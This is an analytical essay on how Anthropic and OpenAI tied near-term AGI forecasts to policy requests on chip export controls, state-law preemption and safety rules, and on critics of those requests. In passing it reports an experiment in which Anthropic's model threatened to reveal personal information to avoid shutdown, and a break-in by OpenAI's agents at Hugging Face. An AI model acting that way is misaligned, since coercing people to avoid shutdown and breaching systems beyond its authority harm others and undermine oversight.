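The forecast of 2026 or 2027 matters so much because a two-year lead is valuable if something decisive happens during it. Schneider raised Nvidia's objection that every chip the United States refuses to sell creates more demand for Huawei. Amodei answered that over 10 to 15 years this was "probably correct" and that China would probably catch up. But he placed the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and called 10 to 15 years "an eternity" in AI.

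If Amodei is right that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, China will have had only two years to build a chip industry that the head of ASML expected to lag by at least ten. If powerful AI arrives in 2040 instead, China will have had fifteen years, during which its AI companies will have bought chips from Huawei and helped it improve. The controls would then have deprived American chipmakers of a large market and left China with its own supply of chips when powerful AI arrived.

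Amodei later became less optimistic about how long export controls could hold back China. In the *Wall Street Journal*, he and Pottinger wrote that China would need "years if not decades" to catch up in chips. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that denying China chips could slow it by no more than a few years, because on longer timescales "they will build their own chips". The case for the policy therefore depends more on powerful AI arriving soon than it did in the op-ed.

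Amodei would refuse to sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off. He argued that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales would only help its AI companies in the meantime, without making it dependent on American suppliers. This is a fair answer to people who want to keep China dependent on Nvidia, but it doesn't show that the controls would achieve much by 2040.

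The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, also supported the controls but was less sure that China would have to import its chips. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, CSIS argued that the controls' success depended on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. It expected both to be exceedingly difficult and thought the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. It also noted renewed optimism among Chinese leaders about making advanced chips at home.

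### Ways around the controls

Amodei called export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He argued that smuggling would be harder at that scale. DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were worth about $1 billion, and a purchase of that size can be hidden. A million at the same price would cost $20 billion. He thought even $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

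He also denied that DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had a mixture of chips. Some were H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the United States banned them, and some were H20s, which were still legal. About 10,000 were H100s, which DeepSeek could only have obtained by smuggling or through a front company abroad. Amodei argued that if the controls didn't work, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. That is a reasonable inference, although the mixture also means that DeepSeek could have bought most of its chips legally. Nvidia insisted that DeepSeek's work was fully compliant. The mixture suggests that the government closes loopholes, but it is weaker evidence that the government closes them in time. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that the Biden administration had not acted decisively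 or quickly enough to maintain America's lead (Chhabra, 2025).

A Chinese company can also train a model without importing chips, by renting them from an American cloud company. Schneider mentioned that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was Oracle's largest customer. Amodei was less worried about renting because the American owner can cut off access at once, whereas a country that holds the chips can make "model after model". He admitted that the customer keeps any model it has already trained, and said renting at scale would eventually have to stop.

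Theft of a model's weights is a more serious problem for the argument, as Anthropic warned in its letter. Schneider reminded Amodei that he had once said a state would succeed in stealing weights if it made this its top priority. Amodei now said that protecting the best models from states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that were getting better at cybersecurity.

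Anthropic was not yet protected at that level. Its policy defined a series of security standards, and in February 2025 it was at the second, which Amodei described as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. The third was meant to stop capable criminals and other non-state groups, and the fourth and fifth to stop governments. Amodei said that running a stolen model is fairly easy but using it to develop the next one is much harder. The thief would also need chips to run many copies. Export controls are therefore still useful after a theft, but they can't secure a unipolar world without far better security at the AI companies.

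Distillation is a cheaper way around the controls. A developer trains a model on another model's answers, and the new model picks up some of the other's abilities. There were reports that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In the essay, Amodei took no position on these reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. He suggested to Schneider a statistical test that could show whether one model had learned from another, since distilled models tend to share the mannerisms of the models they learned from. Companies could also hide their models' reasoning, as some already did. He expected the problem to continue, like other problems in cybersecurity. None of this explains how a company could sell a model worldwide while keeping Chinese developers from learning from it.

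An American company could also release a powerful model for anyone to download. Amodei said he didn't want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, and that weaker ones didn't matter much either way. Releasing a model is legal, so preventing it would require a different kind of rule from export controls on chips.

Given these gaps, a narrower claim is more defensible. Export controls are probably the best single way to limit how many advanced chips China has, which in turn limits how fast it can train new models and how many copies it can run, but controls alone don't determine whether China has powerful AI.

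### Objections to the two worlds

Other critics rejected the choice that Amodei offered. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised the alternatives as living under all-powerful AI owned by either Americans or Chinese. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argued that the United States would not monopolise AI and that Europe, Japan and India would have it too. The engineer said export controls might affect the pace of AI's spread but could not stop it.

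Amodei could accept most of the engineer's argument, because he cared about timing and didn't expect to keep AI from China forever. He disagreed about whether being first by a year or two would matter, which depends on whether a lead in AI grows over time. The country in front may pull further ahead if the best AI systems can design better ones, but it won't if rivals can copy each advance within months.

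Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argued in 2026 that AI models were becoming interchangeable, citing data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. It also noted that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip export controls. The controls may still have slowed China, but the narrowing gap is evidence against the hope that a short lead will become a lasting one, at least with the models built so far.

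Schneider asked how holding back China, home to a sixth of humanity, fitted with *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had hoped that AI would cure diseases for everyone. Amodei saw no conflict, because an American company could let Chinese customers use its models over the internet for drug research or energy while blocking questions about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. He expected the American lead to be short, so the United States would eventually have to negotiate some form of international governance, and he wanted it to do so "from a place of strength". He was sceptical of an agreement before then, as he understood that China had shown little interest in American attempts to discuss AI safety. He thought that two rival powers would hold back only if there were truly compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone.

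### The moratorium on state laws

In a *New York Times* article on 5 June 2025, Amodei also used a near date for powerful AI to argue against a provision in Trump's policy bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He called the provision, which the Senate was considering, "far too blunt an instrument", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*. As evidence that the risks were real, he described an experiment in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal personal information to avoid being shut down.

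His forecast was looser than the ones he had made in January. Fortune (2025) quoted him as believing that AI "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that over ten years "all bets are off". He didn't mention Nobel Prize winners in that passage, and by saying "could" he committed himself to very little. He didn't need a firmer forecast, because a ten-year freeze is risky if there is a fair chance that AI changes greatly at any time before 2035. Someone who thought 2027 far too early could still agree with him.

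Amodei wanted Congress to set a national transparency standard requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models and deal with the risks. Until it did, he argued, a moratorium on state AI laws would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He did not oppose preemption itself. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025) reported that he suggested states pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way once Congress acted. His position fell between that of the states and that of companies that had asked for preemption, such as OpenAI and Google. He also repeated his support for chip controls.

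The libertarian magazine Reason was suspicious of an established company asking for more regulation, and its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. This objection is weaker against a disclosure requirement than it would be against a licensing requirement, because publishing test results costs a large developer little and keeps few competitors out.

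### *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his longest statement on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He discussed AI systems that turn against people, terrorists with biological weapons, dictators who use AI to seize power, and mass unemployment.

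In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further off. He saw "a decent chance" of the early date and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. The one-to-two-year range covers the later half of the period he had called most likely in the DeepSeek essay, and "a decent chance" is weaker than "most likely". In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which runs to mid-2028.

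Amodei had more evidence by this time. The evaluation group METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half of the time at tasks that take a person about four hours. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. Amodei thought that in one or two years AI might be able to build its successor without human help, but he acknowledged that progress might be much slower than he imagined.

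The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, noted that Amodei had written "could" rather than "probably will". Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 at between 1% and 10%, and thought this was enough to justify preparing for it. He worried that Amodei had been less careful in recent interviews, and that people would accuse Amodei of making a foolish prediction if 2027 passed without powerful AI.

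Amodei asked the United States not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He called this perhaps the most important single action available, and compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He had used the same comparison at Davos a week earlier, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). For domestic regulation, he wanted transparency laws first, and stricter rules once there was clearer evidence of particular dangers. He also asked for limits on democratic governments' use of AI, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

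The chip controls had a second purpose in this essay. Amodei thought AI development couldn't be stopped, because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies gave it up. But he thought the democracies could use the controls to slow those countries down by a few years, and use that time to build AI more carefully. This is the two-year buffer he had described to Schneider. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the chips but doubted that such an adversarial view of China would lead to a good outcome.

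A buffer makes AI safer only if the leading companies slow down, and those companies are racing each other as well as China. Amodei answered that democracies could bind all of their own companies by law, which no one could do to China. The plan therefore needs both export controls and domestic regulation, and by his own account American policymakers had largely rejected both.

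## OpenAI's letter and Sam Altman's essays

OpenAI replied to the White House on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic. Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, signed the fifteen-page letter. Lehane (2025) wrote that America's AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He didn't define AGI or say when it would come, and the 2030 date refers only to China's ambitions.

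Lehane mentioned AGI only in the first three pages, before the detailed proposals. OpenAI (2025) dropped the term from its web summary, where it changed the letter's wording on people's freedom to benefit "from AGI" to "from AI as it advances". Anthropic, by contrast, had made its forecast firmer on its website than in its letter.

OpenAI cited competition from China as the reason for urgency. Lehane thought DeepSeek's R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but he took it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He listed four Chinese advantages. As an authoritarian state, China can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money, and it can press its AI on countries that want Chinese infrastructure funds. American state regulations and copyright rules would also hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, and OpenAI was asking the government to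 deal with both.

Most of OpenAI's requests were older than DeepSeek's R1 model, which gave the company a new argument for them. Lehane wrote that the requests derived from the company's "Economic Blueprint", *AI in America* (2025), which came out on 13 January, a week before R1. He described only the copyright proposals as updates.

### Three principles of scaling

Lehane offered three "scaling principles" as evidence of how fast AI was improving:

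1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. Each improvement takes less time than the last. Computers used to need about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, or standard test. That fell to five years, and then to one or two.

The letter's first two principles come almost word for word from Altman's essay of 9 February, *Three Observations* (2025), but the third does not. Altman's third observation was that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Lehane moved the claim about value into his first principle and made the third about benchmarks. He also reused Altman's phrasing, but wrote that he saw no reason to expect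 "advancements", rather than investment, to stop.

The claim about value matters because, if intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. A company that keeps pursuing these gains will lose money unless each is also worth about ten times as much as the last. Altman believed each was worth at least that, but neither he nor Lehane gave evidence.

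Together, the first two principles imply that a developer can keep improving its models on a constant budget. Suppose it spends $100 million on a model every year, and each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence. After a year, costs have fallen tenfold, so $100 million buys what $1 billion would have bought at the start, and the new model is one step better. After two years, it buys what $10 billion would have bought, and the model is two steps better than the first. If costs had stayed the same, the developer would have had to multiply its spending by ten each year to get the same result.

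A customer could use the savings to run more copies instead. Altman asked readers to imagine 1,000 AI software engineers, and then a million. If costs fall tenfold a year, a budget that pays for 1,000 today will pay for a million in three years.

The example's weak point is its rate, because it applies Lehane's tenfold yearly fall to training, but his figure is for the price of *using* a model, which also depends on competition and profit margins. Amodei's guess for training was about fourfold a year, which gives only 0.6 of a step. OpenAI's own illustration doesn't fit the rule well either. Lehane and Altman both wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but a tenfold yearly fall would have cut it only about 30-fold in a year and a half. By November 2025 OpenAI put the fall at about 40-fold a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI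 Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*.

Even with a reliable rate, the principles give no date for AGI. They describe a speed, and a date also requires a distance. Nobody knew how many steps lay between the models of March 2025 and AGI, and the answer would depend on what counts as AGI. On a fixed budget, the wait would be:

| Steps to AGI | Costs fall 4x a year | Costs fall 10x a year | Costs fall 40x a year |
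|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 6.6 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 6 years | 3.7 years |

Counting from the letter, AGI arrives anywhere between mid-2026 and early 2035, or sooner if the developer raises its budget.

Lehane's point about benchmarks doesn't narrow this down. Designers may now make benchmarks only slightly too hard for the best models, in which case models would beat each one sooner even if progress were steady. Beating a benchmark also shows only that a model can do what the benchmark measures.

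### Five requests

OpenAI first asked for relief from state laws. Lehane cited a count of 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. In exchange for relief, companies would voluntarily share information about their models' risks and abilities, and the government would set up secure federal sites for testing the models. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies that took part would get classified warnings about threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from some state liability rules.

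The figure of 781 overstates the problem Lehane's proposal addressed. It covers bills on any AI-related subject, most of which had not become law, whereas the protection he described applied to state rules on the security of frontier models. His one example was California's SB 1047, which the state's governor had vetoed the previous September. It was also uncertain what the government would gain, because the scheme was "purely voluntary" and a company with something to hide could stay out and lose only the benefits.

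This was a change of tone for OpenAI. Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years", as Meyer (2025) wrote in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*.

OpenAI wanted to open chip exports to much more of the world. Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but changing which countries belonged in each. The Biden administration had put most countries in tier 2 and capped their purchases. Under Lehane's plan, any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of smuggling could be in tier 1, and the national caps would end. Tier 2 would hold only countries with a record of letting chips leak to China or its partners, and they could earn a place in tier 1. Tier 3, meaning China and a few countries aligned with it, would stay cut off.

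His reasoning was commercial as well as strategic. He borrowed two terms from marketing: the *total addressable market*, which was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the *serviceable addressable market*, which was the countries that would rather build on American technology. He wanted the government to win over as many of these countries as possible before they committed to Chinese systems. This argument is about market share and does not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

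OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on some details. Lehane suggested that the government could extend its controls to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, a description that fits the H20. He also wanted a coordinated global ban on Huawei's chips. But he wanted openly released American models to be "readily available" to developers in friendly countries. Chinese developers could download those models too, so it is hard to see how the government could keep American AI systems out of tier 3.

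In the letter, Lehane expected Chinese developers to train on whatever they liked, including copyrighted work. If American companies could not rely on fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He argued that fair use covers OpenAI's training because its models learn patterns from existing works and don't reproduce them for the public to consume. He asked the government to intervene in lawsuits where important principles were at stake, release more of its own data, and resist foreign rules such as the European Union's, which let copyright holders opt out of training.

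The race would be over only if American companies had no other way to get the data. But they could pay for licences, which would raise their costs without cutting them off. Lehane allowed for a defeat on copyright, since he wrote that government data would be "particularly important" if the rules tightened. His first scaling principle also included the finding that models improve with more computing at inference, a gain that doesn't depend on new books or newspapers. Losing fair use would plausibly put American companies at a disadvantage, but Lehane did not show that it would decide the race.

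For data centres and power, OpenAI wanted both money and faster construction. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to go into AI infrastructure, and would flow to Chinese-backed projects if the United States was slow. He supported tax credits, loans, guarantees, a sovereign wealth fund and government commitments to buy computing power in advance. To speed up construction, he proposed:

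- a National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law that created the interstate highways, for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines;
- "AI Economic Zones", where developers would get permits faster and could skip some environmental reviews;
- use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government move important orders to the front of the queue, for gas turbines and transformers.

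These measures would work at different speeds. Lehane noted that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. If the new law halved that time, a line begun in 2025 would open in 2030, the year by which he said China meant to be ahead. Priority orders for turbines could help much sooner. OpenAI set no national target for electricity, whereas Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts.

OpenAI's last request was for the government to buy AI faster. Before a federal agency can use a cloud service, the service usually has to pass a security review called FedRAMP. Lehane wrote that this took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the equivalent commercial checks, with no clear evidence that it protected government data any better. He proposed a faster route for companies that met set criteria, which could include US incorporation, a recent outside security test and a model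 of their own in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. Agencies could also get temporary waivers, which would give them new services about a year earlier. OpenAI's scaling principles offer some support for this request. If costs fall tenfold a year, then after an agency has waited 18 months for a model, an equivalent will sell for about a thirtieth of the price.

Lehane also wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified data to do work that has no commercial market, such as nuclear tasks and satellite image analysis. AI companies would need security clearances for their facilities to train these models, and getting those clearances could take a year or longer.

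### What Altman forecast, and to whom

Altman was more willing than Lehane to give dates. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote that it was "possible" that people would have superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses them, within "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI in rare personal blog post* noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, but "a few thousand" is more than one thousand. Two thousand days from the essay would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032.

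On 5 January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He attached no year to this claim about method. In a Bloomberg interview at about the same time, he said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Trump's term, TIME reported. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". NDTV's *Be Wary of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* criticised him because he had admitted in the same interview that 2025, an earlier date he had given for AGI, was "totally random".

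Altman then took the forecast to Trump in a 25-minute phone call days before the inauguration, Kang and Metz reported in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*. According to three people familiar with the call, Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration. He added that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that America would reach AGI before China. NBC Philadelphia reported that the call took place on the Friday before Trump took office, and that he was particularly animated about building AI in the United States instead of China.

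The "probably" from the interview is missing from this account of the call. Altman may have left it out, or the sources may have dropped it when describing the conversation to reporters. Either way, Altman had apparently given the president a date for AGI eight weeks before OpenAI sent the president's advisers a letter that didn't include one.

| Statement | What Altman expected | When | How sure he was |
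|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | "Possible"; "may take longer" |
| *Reflections*, January 2025 | AI agents that join the workforce | 2025 | "May" |
| Bloomberg interview, January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | "Probably" |
| Call with Trump, January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | No hedge reported |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | Anyone can command as much intellect as everyone alive in 2025 | 2035 | "Should" |
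| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | 2026 | "Will likely" |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | "May" |

Altman's AGI forecast is hard to test because his definition kept shifting. OpenAI officially defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025). Altman told Bloomberg that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer, according to Sherwood News. In *Three Observations*, he described AGI as a system that could tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", adding in a footnote that he was not reinterpreting the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. An AI engineer good enough to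 hire would fall well short of what Amodei called powerful AI, so the two men could give similar dates while predicting very different things.

Altman also forecast a more modest near future than Amodei did. In *Three Observations* he described an AI software engineer that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. He expected its effects to come from using a thousand or a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. He thought life would go on mostly as before in the short run.

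By June, Altman hardly used the term AGI. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) announced that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". It asked readers to consider how strange "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, which implies that he thought AGI had more or less arrived. Later in the year he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood. Instead of AGI, he wrote about AI that speeds up AI research. He argued that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, and he called the help scientists already got from AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

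### From electricity to superintelligence

OpenAI's next major letter to the White House was mostly about electricity. In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had introduced the idea of an "electron gap" with China. Anthropic had pointed out in July that China was adding capacity far faster than the United States. In 2024 China added 429 gigawatts, equal to a third of the entire American grid, and the United States added 51. On 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked the government to adopt a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. That was about twice what the country had added in 2024, but it was meant to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of old power stations as well as AI.

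Lehane again gave 2030 as the date by which China aimed to lead the world in AI. He again gave no date for AGI, which he mentioned only when describing OpenAI's mission. His list of requests no longer included copyright or chip exports, which had been two of the five headings in March. The financial requests were more specific than before. He wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment, and he proposed a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials. He also suggested a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work.

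OpenAI still proposed preemption, but in a narrower form. It would shield companies that worked voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, from state laws on frontier model safety. Lehane now praised the states as "laboratories for democracy" on matters such as child safety and education. He also praised the government for a faster version of FedRAMP.

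OpenAI was more willing to put dates on scientific discoveries by AI. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* described existing systems as "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". Particle.news reported that the company expected AI to make very small discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, on the company's tenth anniversary, Altman called superintelligence "almost certain" within another decade, or by the end of 2035. That is later than "a few thousand days" suggests, but he expressed much more confidence in it.

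On 6 April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page paper of policy proposals for superintelligence, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, the paper treats the transition to superintelligence as already under way and expects AI to progress from tasks that take hours to projects that take months. On the web page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI warned that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". The proposals included a public wealth fund and a safety net that responds quickly to upheaval, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI also wanted to rethink the tax system and the length of the working day, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New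 Deal'* (2026).

These ideas went far beyond anything in the company's letters to the White House, but OpenAI committed to little. It called them "intentionally early and exploratory", and Altman told Axios that "some will be good" and "some will be bad", as Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* reported.

Two months later, OpenAI dropped its insistence on voluntary testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Amodei, writing the same month, wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. OpenAI also called for yearly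 independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and stronger export controls.

The company still wanted preemption, but on different terms. In March 2025 it had offered to cooperate voluntarily in return for protection from state laws. Now it wanted Congress to copy the main requirements of recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, add to them, and only then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". It also now opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms.

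Recursive self-improvement was the main new reason. OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in existing systems and thought that it might become the defining safety problem of the coming decade and that policymakers could not measure how far it had gone. Political timing probably mattered as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* pointed out that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House, and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. A federal law looked more likely, so OpenAI had good reason to try to influence its contents.

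Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, asking Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities", and wrote that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. He added that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it could be done safely. He wanted a rule requiring companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached, which would cover the July break-in by OpenAI's own agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

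He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development "should slow or stop". Lehane had mentioned China on most pages of the March 2025 letter as the reason America could not risk delay, but China does not appear in the September essay.

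## Critics of policy built on these forecasts

Only some of the companies' critics thought the forecasts were wrong. Others argued that the dates served the companies' interests whether or not they were right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that officials can learn little from a laboratory breakthrough about when society will change. Some safety advocates took the forecasts seriously and asked why the companies had requested so little.

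### A pitch to investors and officials

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, makes the broadest case that forecasts of AGI benefit the companies that issue them. The institute is a research group that studies the power of technology companies. The report's first chapter, "AI's False Gods", begins with AGI, the subject of the institute's *The AGI Mythology*.

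Companies that build very large models need constant investment in chips and data centres, and they attract it partly by promising that AGI is close. The money strengthens the few firms that already control the data and computing power. The same promise helps persuade governments, because if some company is bound to build AGI, officials have a reason to help American firms build it first and an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. AI Now wrote that the US government had become the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump.

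AI Now also complained that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large and vague that they can outweigh any harm. Its example was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people were bad at cooperating on the climate and AGI had a better chance of solving the problem. Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to show how the fix would work. Lehane made a similar argument when he told the White House that without fair use the AI race would effectively be over.

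AI Now argues that people who warn about AI help the industry as much as those who promote it, because their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage a race in which the United States must keep dangerous technology from China. Anthropic is an obvious target for this criticism because it combined warnings about biological weapons with requests for export controls.

AI Now cited the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed to meet its goals. One failure forty years ago is weak evidence about today's forecasts, but it shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to spend heavily on unproven technology.

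AI Now's evidence against the forecasts themselves has weakened. It cited a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That answer gives no date, and by 2025 the companies were also relying on reinforcement learning. AI Now also cited with approval the view that models can only reflect and remix what people have already made. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But it still matters who gains from a forecast, because a company can profit even from one that comes true.

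The AI Now Institute doesn't sell chips or models, but it does have a cause. Its *Artificial Power* is largely about holding big technology firms to account, and talk of AGI competes with that cause for officials' attention.

Amodei conceded part of the critics' case in August 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models take so much computing to train and run. He also said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

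### Sacks, Nvidia and regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* usually means an industry gaining control of the officials who regulate it. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into passing rules that Anthropic could easily follow and its smaller competitors could not. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). According to Lee, in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory.

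By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House post. On *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, he and the investor Gavin Baker renewed the attack. Baker said that several people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Sacks then wrote on X that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that AI models would wait in line for approval, while China would impose no such delay on its own companies.

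Sacks and Baker are both investors, and rules that slow AI companies can cost investors money. Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses the warnings to gain an advantage over startups, because Anthropic badly needs data centres and would suffer if the warnings stirred up opposition to them. Anthropic could still benefit if every AI company bears the damage and it alone gets the advantage.

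Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic began over chips. Anthropic had defended the AI Diffusion Rule, citing smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these examples as tall tales in May 2025. In June Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that companies develop technology safely by doing it in the open. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had asked for a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Nvidia had a clear financial interest in the dispute, because restrictions Anthropic had urged on the H20 chip had just cost it billions of dollars in sales.

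Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

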